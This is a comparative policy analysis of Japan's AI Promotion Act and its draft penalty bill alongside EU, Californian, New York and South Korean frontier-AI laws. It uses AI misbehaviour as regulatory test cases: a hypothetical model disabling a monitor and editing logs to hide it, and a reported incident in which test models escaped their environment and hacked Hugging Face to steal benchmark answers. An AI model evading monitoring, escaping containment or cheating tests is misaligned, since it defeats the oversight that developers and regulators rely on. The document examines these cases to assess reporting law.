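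The US government had obtained much more in August 2024, through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that were also not legally binding. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the institute was to receive the companies' models "prior to and following their public release". Since both countries' agreements are voluntary, their voluntary form does not explain why Japan's are weaker. A more likely explanation is that the US government has more power over companies based in the United States, and its institute had more to offer them.

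In an emergency proposal of 19 December 2025, a digital policy group in Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party set two goals for Japan AISI: that developers around the world entrust it with evaluating frontier models before announcing or releasing them, and that it become better at evaluating cybersecurity. The group expected the institute to rely on other public and private bodies at first and build its own capacity later. It wanted the institute to grow from 30 staff to 60, pay experts more than ordinary civil servants, and measure itself against its British counterpart.

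The public evidence indicates that Japan AISI has not tested a frontier model before its release. Politicians would probably not have made pre-release evaluation an urgent goal if Japan AISI had already been doing it regularly, and the memorandum with OpenAI, which came five months later, does not show that this had changed. Japan AISI may have run a confidential test, but that would not reassure the public, and outsiders could not check whether the developer had acted on the results.

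In February 2025, Japan and Singapore released a joint report on testing the safety of language models in different languages, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* (2025). Such testing is useful because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese. But researchers can do it with models that are already on sale, so it does not require a developer to change its release plans.

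In May 2026, Japan also expected early access to Anthropic's frontier model Claude Mythos, which was not yet available to the general public, according to The Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic*. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had told her of plans to give Japan's government and companies access within two weeks. Mythos is good at finding weaknesses in software, and Japan wanted to fix those in its own systems before attackers could use them, not to decide whether the model was safe to release. The offer came through the US Treasury rather than through Japan AISI's memorandum with Anthropic, which was then seven months old.

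## Japan's AI law and its move towards penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which contains no penalties, on 28 May 2025. Eighteen months later, a government panel outlined a bill that would let the state order providers of highly capable AI to make their services safer, and punish those that refuse. The government has not yet finalised the bill or submitted it to parliament.

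### A law with one duty for companies

*Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), classes the Act as a "fundamental law", a Japanese form of framework law. Most of the Act's 28 articles are about government. They create an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet, and require it to draw up a national AI Basic Plan. In a newsletter on the legislation, One Asia Lawyers (2026) describe Article 7 as effectively the only article addressed to companies.

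Under Article 7, businesses that use AI in their work are to cooperate with national and local government measures. FPF reads this as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", a common type of obligation in Japanese law that requires only reasonable efforts. The Cabinet Office writes in its summary that businesses must cooperate. Its wording is the better guide to what the government expects, but the difference has had little practical effect because the Act has no sanction for companies that don't cooperate.

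Under Article 16, the state's main tool, the government gathers information on AI trends and analyses cases in which improper or inappropriate development or use of AI has infringed people's rights or interests. It can then respond with "guidance, advice, provision of information and other necessary measures", according to the Act as quoted by 日本時事新聞. It cannot force a company to answer questions or change a product.

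An app that makes sexual images of real people without their consent fits Article 16 well because it has already infringed somebody's rights, but a model that gives good advice on growing a virus fits it badly until someone uses the advice. The government could still ask the developer about the model as part of its general information gathering, but the developer could decline to answer.

Publicity was meant to make up for some of this weakness. In January 2025, Jiji Press reported that the government planned to publish the names of malicious businesses and had decided against penalties and improvement orders. Article 16 does not list publishing names as a measure, so officials would have to treat it as providing information or as another "necessary measure".

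The Act also has a review clause, which requires the government to examine how the law is working in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. In April 2026 the law firm White & Case (2026) still described the Act as not a major departure from Japan's earlier soft-law policy. Six months later, the government began using the review clause to reconsider that policy.

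### Why the government left penalties out

The AI Strategic Council and its study group on AI legislation explained the reasoning behind the Act in their final interim report, which the Cabinet Office published on 4 February 2025. The study group had heard from 15 researchers, companies and other witnesses, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. The public sent 4,557 comments on the draft, 340 of them from 38 organisations, according to the Cabinet Office's summary of the consultation.

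The drafters accepted that penalties make a rule more effective, because a public body can then compel a company to obey. But they were concerned about innovation, and they also argued that rules restricting people's rights have to be clear and that working out their proper scope takes time. They acknowledged that with guidelines, the government may have to rely on companies to act voluntarily.

The drafters therefore proposed that the government should respect companies' own initiative and regulate by law only where it cannot expect voluntary efforts to deal with a problem. Ministries should use existing laws first. Any new restriction should protect only rights and interests that need protection, and should make clear what companies may still do. The drafters also asked how a rule should treat researchers who build an unsafe AI system to study safety.

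This test is sensible for most uses of AI, but it requires officials to know whether voluntary efforts are working, which is hard with frontier models. The drafters understood this and wanted a legal basis for asking domestic and foreign companies for information, but the Act made answering voluntary in practice. A company with poor safeguards could withhold the information that would show its voluntary efforts had failed.

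Waiting for evidence of failure is also dangerous when the first failure could be a catastrophe. The interim report lists 14 kinds of AI risk in a table, with the laws that apply to each. For the risk that people lose control of AGI, the drafters entered "none", the only such entry, but did not propose a new law. For cyberattacks, they listed offences such as creating a computer virus, which apply to the attacker but may not cover the developer whose model helped. They left AI-assisted weapons and the national security side of cyberattacks for the relevant ministries to study further.

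The drafters left open the possibility of binding rules later. They wanted the government to consider revising the system if new risks appeared that existing rules could not handle. They also warned that large groups of connected AI systems might one day behave unexpectedly and cause disorder across society. MIC had raised much the same concern about networked AI in 2016.

### Companies that did not cooperate

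The government set up a working group in October 2026 to review the Act. At its first meeting, one participant said that voluntary information gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. Another point in the minutes was that the article's provision on infringements assumes someone's rights have already been infringed, so it was unclear whether the government could ask for a report when there was only a risk of harm.

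The working group went further in its outline of 18 November, recording the refusals to cooperate without identifying the businesses or the inquiries. It did not connect the refusals with any product, including xAI's Grok, although sexualised images made with Grok would be a natural subject for an Article 16 inquiry. 日本時事新聞 covered the outline in detail but reported no case in which an inquiry led a company to change its practices.

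The companies' anonymity is odd, since publicity was the Act's main substitute for penalties. Officials may have had good reasons for it, such as confidentiality or doubts about whether a particular refusal was serious enough. But a company has little to fear from the threat of publicity if it can refuse an inquiry and stay unnamed even in the written complaint about refusals.

Under the interim report's test, the refusals are strong evidence for compulsory reporting, because they show that the government cannot rely on companies to supply information voluntarily. They are weaker evidence for compulsory safety measures, because a company with excellent safeguards might still refuse to discuss them, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The working group justified safety duties mainly by citing growing concern in 2026 about AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons, and about unexpected behaviour by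 AI systems.

### From a revised plan to a draft bill

The review began under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had presented Japan's first AI principles at Takamatsu in 2016. On 19 December 2025 she asked her AI minister to expand the AI Basic Plan by summer 2026 and include institutional reform, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper. A working group met four times in February and March 2026 to discuss that reform.

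The government published a draft of the revised plan in June. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relays a Jiji report, links the draft's warning about cyberattacks to advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At that stage, the government's main response to misuse was closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers.

JANE, the business federation that had objected to parts of Japan's first AI principles, complained that companies had less than a week to comment on the draft plan, and asked for about a month. One Asia Lawyers report that the cabinet adopted the plan on 14 July, with a promise of "active and constant review" of the AI Promotion Act and related rules.

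On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary asked the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, to press ahead with reviewing the Act and strengthening Japan AISI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The working group, chaired by George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, first met six days later. Four of its seven members had served on the bodies behind the 2025 interim report. Three of those four had also helped to write a 2024 paper for a ruling-party project team, which discussed whether frontier models needed legal regulation, an idea the government was now revisiting.

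At the group's second meeting, on 11 November, officials presented a grid that divided AI into systems above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into specified risks and all others. Only one of the four combinations, high-performance AI with specified risks, strongly needed binding law. Existing laws and guidelines would cover the other three.

The group did not approve a final text that day, but its secretariat proposed four elements for a law: safety duties, reports to the state, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. The outline of 18 November, which members considered in writing instead of at a meeting, added a larger role for Japan AISI. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill.

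The outline of a bill with penalties came 30 days after the working group's first meeting, while the earlier study group had spent six months on recommendations for a law without penalties. Speed is an advantage if dangerous models are already in use, but it left companies little time to comment. The working group heard from six of them only a week before it received the outline.

### What the proposal would require

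The table compares the present Act with the proposal as it stood in November.

| Stage | AI Promotion Act | November 2026 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Businesses that use AI, in general terms | Providers of highly capable AI services with a certain level of use in Japan |
| Safety measures | Guidelines that companies may ignore | A legal duty to guard against specified risks |
| Information | Voluntary answers to state inquiries | Duties to report serious harm and answer the state's requests |
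| Poor safeguards | Guidance and advice | A recommendation, then an order |
| Refusal | No penalty | A penalty for defying a reporting duty or an order |

Coverage would depend on what the AI can do and how widely people use it in Japan. The working group wanted to include only AI that could play a "core role" in causing serious harm, and to consider leaving out specialised systems that are low-risk by design. It has not set a performance threshold. A company that builds another developer's model into its product would not automatically have the same duties as that developer. People who use AI would not face the new penalties, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

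A model that its developer uses only inside the company would apparently not qualify, because nobody in Japan is using it as a service. This matters for loss of control, because the OpenAI agent that broke out of a restricted environment in September 2026 was still in training, and a law on services might not have applied to it. Members also pointed out at the first meeting that if a Japanese firm runs a model with public weights whose developer is unknown, there is no obvious upstream company to take responsibility.

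The risks are limited to AI-enabled cyberattacks and weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. Kyodo reported that the safety measures would include making AI refuse questions about cyberattack methods and biological weapons, and preventing it from unintentionally breaking into other companies' servers.

The duty to prevent unintended intrusions is the closest Japan has come to giving its 2016 controllability principle legal force, because it covers what an AI system does without being asked. It is narrower than the 2017 draft guidelines, which also included shutdown and human supervision. Providers would also need to know how reliable their safeguards must be. No developer can guarantee that a model will refuse every dangerous question, so the law or its detailed rules would have to define an acceptable failure rate or leave officials to judge each case.

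Providers would report serious harm themselves and would have to answer government requests for information. The working group wanted the government to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm had occurred or might occur. This would correct a weakness in Article 16, under which officials have to wait for an injury.

Enforcement would start with a recommendation. For example, if a provider released a model without testing it properly and a criminal used it to shut down a hospital's computers, the provider would have to report the harm. If officials found its safeguards inadequate, they could recommend better ones and then order the provider to adopt them. The provider would face a penalty for failing to report or for defying the order, but not for skipping the tests. If it reported the harm and fixed the problem when first asked, it would pay nothing under this law.

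The working group calls these "indirect" penalties. Under them, the government does not need to define every unsafe practice in advance, and a company gets a specific instruction before it risks punishment. But they give developers less reason to be careful before release. Participants at the first meeting had raised the possibility of direct punishment and emergency orders where public safety was at stake, but the working group chose not to recommend direct penalties.

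The outline of 18 November is inconsistent about when penalties apply. In one passage the working group wrote that penalties should follow if a company ignores a recommendation or a request for a report. In its list of the law's contents, penalties apply to breaches of reporting duties and orders. Kyodo later reported that the bill would penalise a company only after it had ignored both a recommendation and an order, which supports the second version.

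**The size of the penalties** remains uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, on-site inspections, and penalties for false reports. Neither Jiji's English report, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, nor Kyodo's account relayed by IT之家 mentions these figures, and the outline of 18 November set no maximum. Faisal's description of the steps leading to a penalty does match Kyodo's. The amounts are plausible but provisional, since parliament could change them.

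A fine of that size would matter to a small Japanese company but hardly to a leading US developer. An order might matter more, especially if customers and other governments learned that a provider had defied it.

The working group wrote that foreign companies would "naturally" be covered if people in Japan used their services enough. According to Jiji, the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. However, it is unclear how Japan would collect a fine from a provider with no office or assets in the country, or what it would do if such a provider ignored an order.

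The government wants to finalise the bill early and submit it. Faisal expects this to happen in the 2027 ordinary parliamentary session, which would normally open in January.

### What the companies asked for

The six companies at the hearing on 11 November were NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions (a Japanese developer of language models), Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. The Cabinet Office has kept the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI confidential. 日本時事新聞 describes the papers from Anthropic, Google and SB Intuitions.

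| Company | Position on binding rules | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Supports clear rules and government oversight for frontier developers | Reports and evaluations that several countries would accept |
| Google | Warns against a "rigid" approach and duties before release | Incident reports mainly for actual serious harm in Japan |
| SB Intuitions | Accepts reporting if the state asks only for what it needs | Protection for trade secrets and equal treatment of foreign services |

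Anthropic called voluntary efforts by AI developers "insufficient" and suggested that binding duties could include reporting serious incidents and publishing or filing a risk report every six months. Anthropic already commits to risk reports at least that often in its own safety policy, so such a duty would probably be less of a burden for it than for some competitors. Its support is therefore less surprising, though this isn't a reason to think the proposal is bad.

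Anthropic also wanted reports under the Hiroshima framework to count towards the new legal duty. This would give companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme that several frontier developers have ignored. But the legal duty would then have the scheme's weaknesses, such as unchecked and incomplete answers. Japan could avoid this by accepting a Hiroshima report as a starting point and requiring answers to further questions about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

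Google wanted incident reporting to focus on cases that had caused serious harm in Japan, whereas the working group wanted the government to have information when harm might still occur. Google's approach would mean fewer reports of trivial faults, but Japanese officials might learn too late that a model had nearly helped someone make a weapon or had caused a serious incident in another country.

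Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its country of origin or whether it publishes its model weights. SB Intuitions warned that domestic companies would bear an unfair share of the burden if the rules did not cover foreign companies and servers.

The working group accepted much of what the companies wanted. Its outline calls for consistency with foreign rules, care with trade secrets, less duplicated reporting and coverage of foreign services. The group did not decide how far to follow Google on duties before release. A provider that must have safeguards in place as soon as people can use its service will need to do some of the work before then, even if the law does not require prior approval.

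### A narrow exception that covers the gravest risks

The working group thinks it is keeping to Japan's general approach. It wrote that regulating the development and use of AI as such was "not appropriate", and that there was "no need to change" the policy of promoting research and adoption. It also rejected a single law for all AI risks.

Other government decisions support this reading. On 18 August 2026 an expert panel approved transparency principles for generative AI that apply to foreign and domestic businesses but have no legal force or penalties. Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, criticised them for neglecting people's rights. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz*, reports that the government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws and rules to make it easier to use AI.

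The planned penalties preserve some of Japan's cooperative style, because officials would first ask, then order, and punish only those who still refused. In mid-November Kyodo News, again relayed by IT之家 (2026), said the aim was to ensure the state could act against malicious companies that refused to discuss a problem. Making the recommendations enforceable might not affect developers that always follow them.

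For most Japanese businesses, then, soft law would continue much as before. Faisal calls the bill a "clear break" with the light-touch approach, which is closer to the truth for the few companies that provide frontier AI. The exception covers the risks for which voluntary action is least likely to be enough. This is consistent with the 2025 interim report, which called for binding rules where voluntary efforts could not be relied on. By November 2026 the government had decided that some frontier risks met that test.

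## How binding laws treat the same risks

The European Union, California and South Korea place legal duties on developers of the most capable AI models, and New York will from 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the US think tank AEI, compares it with California's and New York's. These laws cover many of the same risks as the Hiroshima Code, but they give authorities very different powers over developers that do not comply.

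### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act has rules for every general-purpose model on the European market and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. It must also secure the model against attackers and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

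Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The Act lets the Commission restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

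The European Commission reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

The Act describes the duties in general terms. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet their legal duties, while other providers must show this another way. The code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories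 write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model and, with some exceptions, have independent outsiders evaluate the model.

### California, New York and South Korea

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires these developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risks of using a model internally. These developers must also publish a report with each new model.

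SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore includes loss of control, while the Hiroshima Code covers little more than self-replication on this risk. The definition is narrower on cyberattacks. If a model wrote the code for an attack on a hospital while a criminal supervised every step, the attack would seem to fall outside it.

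The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops that ban and copies most of California's wording. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, and requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also delayed enforcement until January 2027.

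South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Korean officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*), but the EU's duties had applied for five months by then. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a guide by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, lists three conditions a model must meet for the duties to apply: at least 10^26 operations in training, cutting-edge technology, and likely widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. The model's provider must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its life, set up a risk-management system and send the results to the science ministry.

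The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, during which officials will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a loss of life. The Korean duties are therefore in force, but with little enforcement for now.

### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the threat to these laws comes from the courts and Congress.

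Two drafts in Congress would override state AI laws. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Senate version would free developers from state rules but give the federal government a power over releases that neither California nor New York has.

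Both are still proposals, so SB 53 continues to apply, and California is trying to strengthen it. On 18 November 2026, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Around the start of December, the attorney general and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits" (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

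### The regimes compared

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Hiroshima Code | Japan's draft bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status, December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force, with a grace period | Voluntary | Not yet before parliament |
| Covered models | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP, with a link to New York | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus two other conditions | "The most advanced AI systems" | Highly capable services with enough use in Japan |
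| Loss of control | Named in the code | Named | Named | General duty to manage risk | Self-replication | Unexpected behaviour that seriously disrupts society |
| Cyber and weapons | Both named in the code | Weapons, and cyberattacks without human oversight | Same as California | General duty to manage risk | Both named | Both named |
| Models used only inside the company | Partly, but the text is unclear | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Testing before release | Apparently not |
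| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No specific deadline in the main duties | "As appropriate" | Serious harm, with no deadline yet |
| Outside evaluation | Expected under the code, and the AI Office can test models | Developers disclose how far they used it | Same as California | Not among the main duties | Encouraged | Undecided |
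| Power to stop a release | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | None | None on safety grounds | Corrective orders | None | Safety orders of uncertain scope |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None | Reportedly 100 million yen, and prison for individuals |

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. The company would probably worry more about publicity or a lawsuit than about California's fine, much as it would under a voluntary code.

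Both American state laws require every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but only developers with more than $500 million in revenue can be fined for failing to do so.

### Why the laws count calculations

Legislators use compute thresholds because a developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and D is the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26, the developer could use a little over three times as many parameters and tokens.

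The thresholds count the total operations used to train a model, not the speed of the chips. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would pass the EU's threshold after 29 days and California's after about 290. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold in operations per second, which would describe how fast a computer runs rather than how much computation went into a model.

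California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by shifting effort from pretraining to these later stages. Kaplan saw this loophole in a limit based on perplexity.

Training compute is still a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may match older models that needed far more. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a finished model reason for longer, which adds capability without adding to the training total. And a badly designed model can cross the threshold without being able to do much harm.

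A capability test measures the danger more directly, for example by checking whether a model can break into a well-defended network. But a developer can run the full test only after training, and the test may miss an ability because the tester is weak or the model hides it. A company also needs to know in advance whether a law covers it. A member of Japan's working group warned that businesses would hold back if they could not tell, 日本時事新聞 reported.

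The EU partly combines the two approaches. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, though the provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold based on its capabilities. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the state's definitions. It must consider whether developers could apply a new definition before training and whether outsiders could verify it.

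Compute is probably the best basis for deciding which developers must test their models, and the test results for deciding which safeguards they need. SB 53 is already close to this because it requires every large developer to include capability thresholds in its framework, though each company sets its own.

### An unreleased model that evades its safeguards

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer has not released the model, but its engineers use it to write code. On 7 December 2026, they discover that for the past week the model has been switching off a monitoring tool and editing the logs to hide this. The model has stayed on the developer's servers, and nobody has been hurt.

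**In California**, this could be a critical safety incident. SB 53's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes the initial judgment of whether the risk has increased enough. If it has, the developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) by 22 December. If the incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

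Cal OES would review the report and could pass it to the governor, legislators or the federal government. It could not order the developer to switch the model off or delay its release. The attorney general could sue for up to $1 million if the developer had failed to report or had broken its own framework.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They can submit these summaries and incident reports confidentially through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials might therefore learn of the problem even if the developer decided it was not a critical incident, but perhaps not until March.

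**In New York**, the developer would have no duty to report in December. If it made the discovery on 7 January 2027 and used the model in the state, it would have 72 hours, until 10 January, to report. That period starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so delaying a formal finding would not extend the deadline. The new office could share the report with other authorities, including the attorney general, but the Act gives it no power to order a shutdown.

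In the EU, the AI Office should already know about the model if the developer plans to sell it there, because providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold. It is less clear whether they must report the edited logs. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and editing logs probably does not qualify. If the model had copied its weights to an outside server, a signatory of the code would have five days to make a first report.

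It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models used only inside a company. Its preamble generally excludes them, but adds that systemic-risk models should always meet the relevant obligations. The AI Office could ask for information and press for better safeguards. Its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern the model's availability on the market, so they may not let it stop engineers from using the model internally.

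**In South Korea**, the law applies to companies that develop and provide AI, and this model has not yet been offered to anyone. If it were, the provider would have to include how it handled the risk in the results it sends to the science ministry. The ministry can issue corrective orders, but during the grace period it would be unlikely to act on an incident that hurt nobody.

Japan's present AI Promotion Act does not require the developer to tell anyone. The draft bill would probably not change that, since it is aimed at services that people in Japan use. The Hiroshima Code encourages the developer to share the information but sets no deadline.

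Of these regimes, only California's sets a fixed date in December for an incident that stays inside the company and injures nobody, and whether that date applies depends on the developer's judgement of the risk.

### The incident that California's law did not catch

In a more serious case in July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board the systems were using to coordinate, and that 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to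 the broadcaster KQED.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and the law did not require reports for those either.

The text of SB 53 makes Snow's reading plausible. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the attack hurt anyone or did $1 billion in damage. Only the clause on deception might have applied, and a model that breaks into another company has not necessarily deceived its developer. The Institute for Law & AI, which also examined the New York and Illinois laws, was less sure and found the answer "far from clear".

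Either way, this is a serious flaw. The legislature wanted timely reports so that officials would learn of dangerous abilities as they emerged, and hundreds of agents attacking another company without instructions is a clear example. A duty to report any unauthorised access to an outside system would have covered the attack without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

California had other ways to respond. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A voluntary code gives nobody the power to subpoena AI developers, and Japan's AI Promotion Act does not give the government that power either.

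### Whether the laws changed what developers did

Judging the effect of a binding law, like that of a voluntary commitment, requires asking what developers would have done without it. A developer that publishes a framework after a legal deadline may have intended to publish it anyway.

The leading developers' frameworks are weak evidence of the laws' influence. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as good practice, and New York's legislators repeated the finding. For Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the laws mainly made an existing practice harder to abandon. A large developer that changes its framework in any important way must now publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

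Signatures to the EU's code are better evidence, because some came from companies that have not filed a report under a voluntary equivalent, the Hiroshima framework. Two of these are Mistral AI, which signed the code in 2025, and xAI, which signed only its safety chapter. Both signed around the time the legal duties began. The most likely explanation is that the code helps a company meet a legal duty and a Hiroshima report does not. Meta has neither signed the code nor filed a report, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements.

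However, signing the EU's code does not by itself make a company's conduct safer. Mistral signed it but still had no public safety framework in July 2026, although the code mainly covers what companies give the AI Office rather than what they publish.

Companies' written procedures for reporting incidents are also mixed evidence of the effect of legislation. Anthropic's are fairly clearly a result of it, since they appear in a document about complying with it. But OpenAI still had no such written requirement months after SB 53 took effect, which suggests that even a binding duty does not quickly lead every company to put the requirement in writing.

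In August 2026 OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Companies promise this sort of pause in their safety frameworks, and by then California's SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its own. But the announcement came less than a month after OpenAI's revelations about Hugging Face, so it had good reasons to be careful even without the law. The pause would be much stronger evidence that SB 53 influenced OpenAI if internal documents showed managers discussing their obligations under it.

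Outsiders have also used SB 53 to try to hold a company to its own framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the relevant passage of its framework was ambiguous. Before 2026 such a dispute would have been about the company's reputation, but now a court could have to decide what the passage means.

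Incident reports might be the best evidence, but the public cannot see them. They are exempt from public records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and Cal OES will not start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028. Until then, it is hard to tell whether developers have reported many incidents or none.

There is no sign yet that a frontier developer has been fined under any of these laws. In Europe, the AI Office has held technical talks with providers since 2025 about how they assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice". The talks may well have led companies to change their tests. But like Japanese administrative guidance, they take place largely in private, so their effect is hard to measure. The difference is that the AI Office can now fine a provider if talks fail.

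On this evidence, binding law has done more than the Hiroshima Code to bring reluctant companies into a safety scheme. It is too early to tell whether binding law has made any model safer.

### Objections to binding rules

Cost is a weaker objection to these laws than to AI regulation in general, because they apply to so few companies. California imposes only light duties on developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and a large developer can put the required information in a system card it would publish anyway. More of the burden comes from overlap, since a single incident could require reports to California, New York and the EU, with different deadlines and definitions. Both states can accept an equivalent federal report, but neither law allows this for reports to foreign governments.

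The laws may also go out of date, a risk of AI legislation that Japanese ministries have long warned about. California's law is already showing signs of this, since legislators and OpenAI were both seeking changes within a year of its taking effect. New York's law is more flexible because the new office can add reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature. This makes it harder for companies to know what they will have to do, but a rule on incident reports that is slow to change may be worse.

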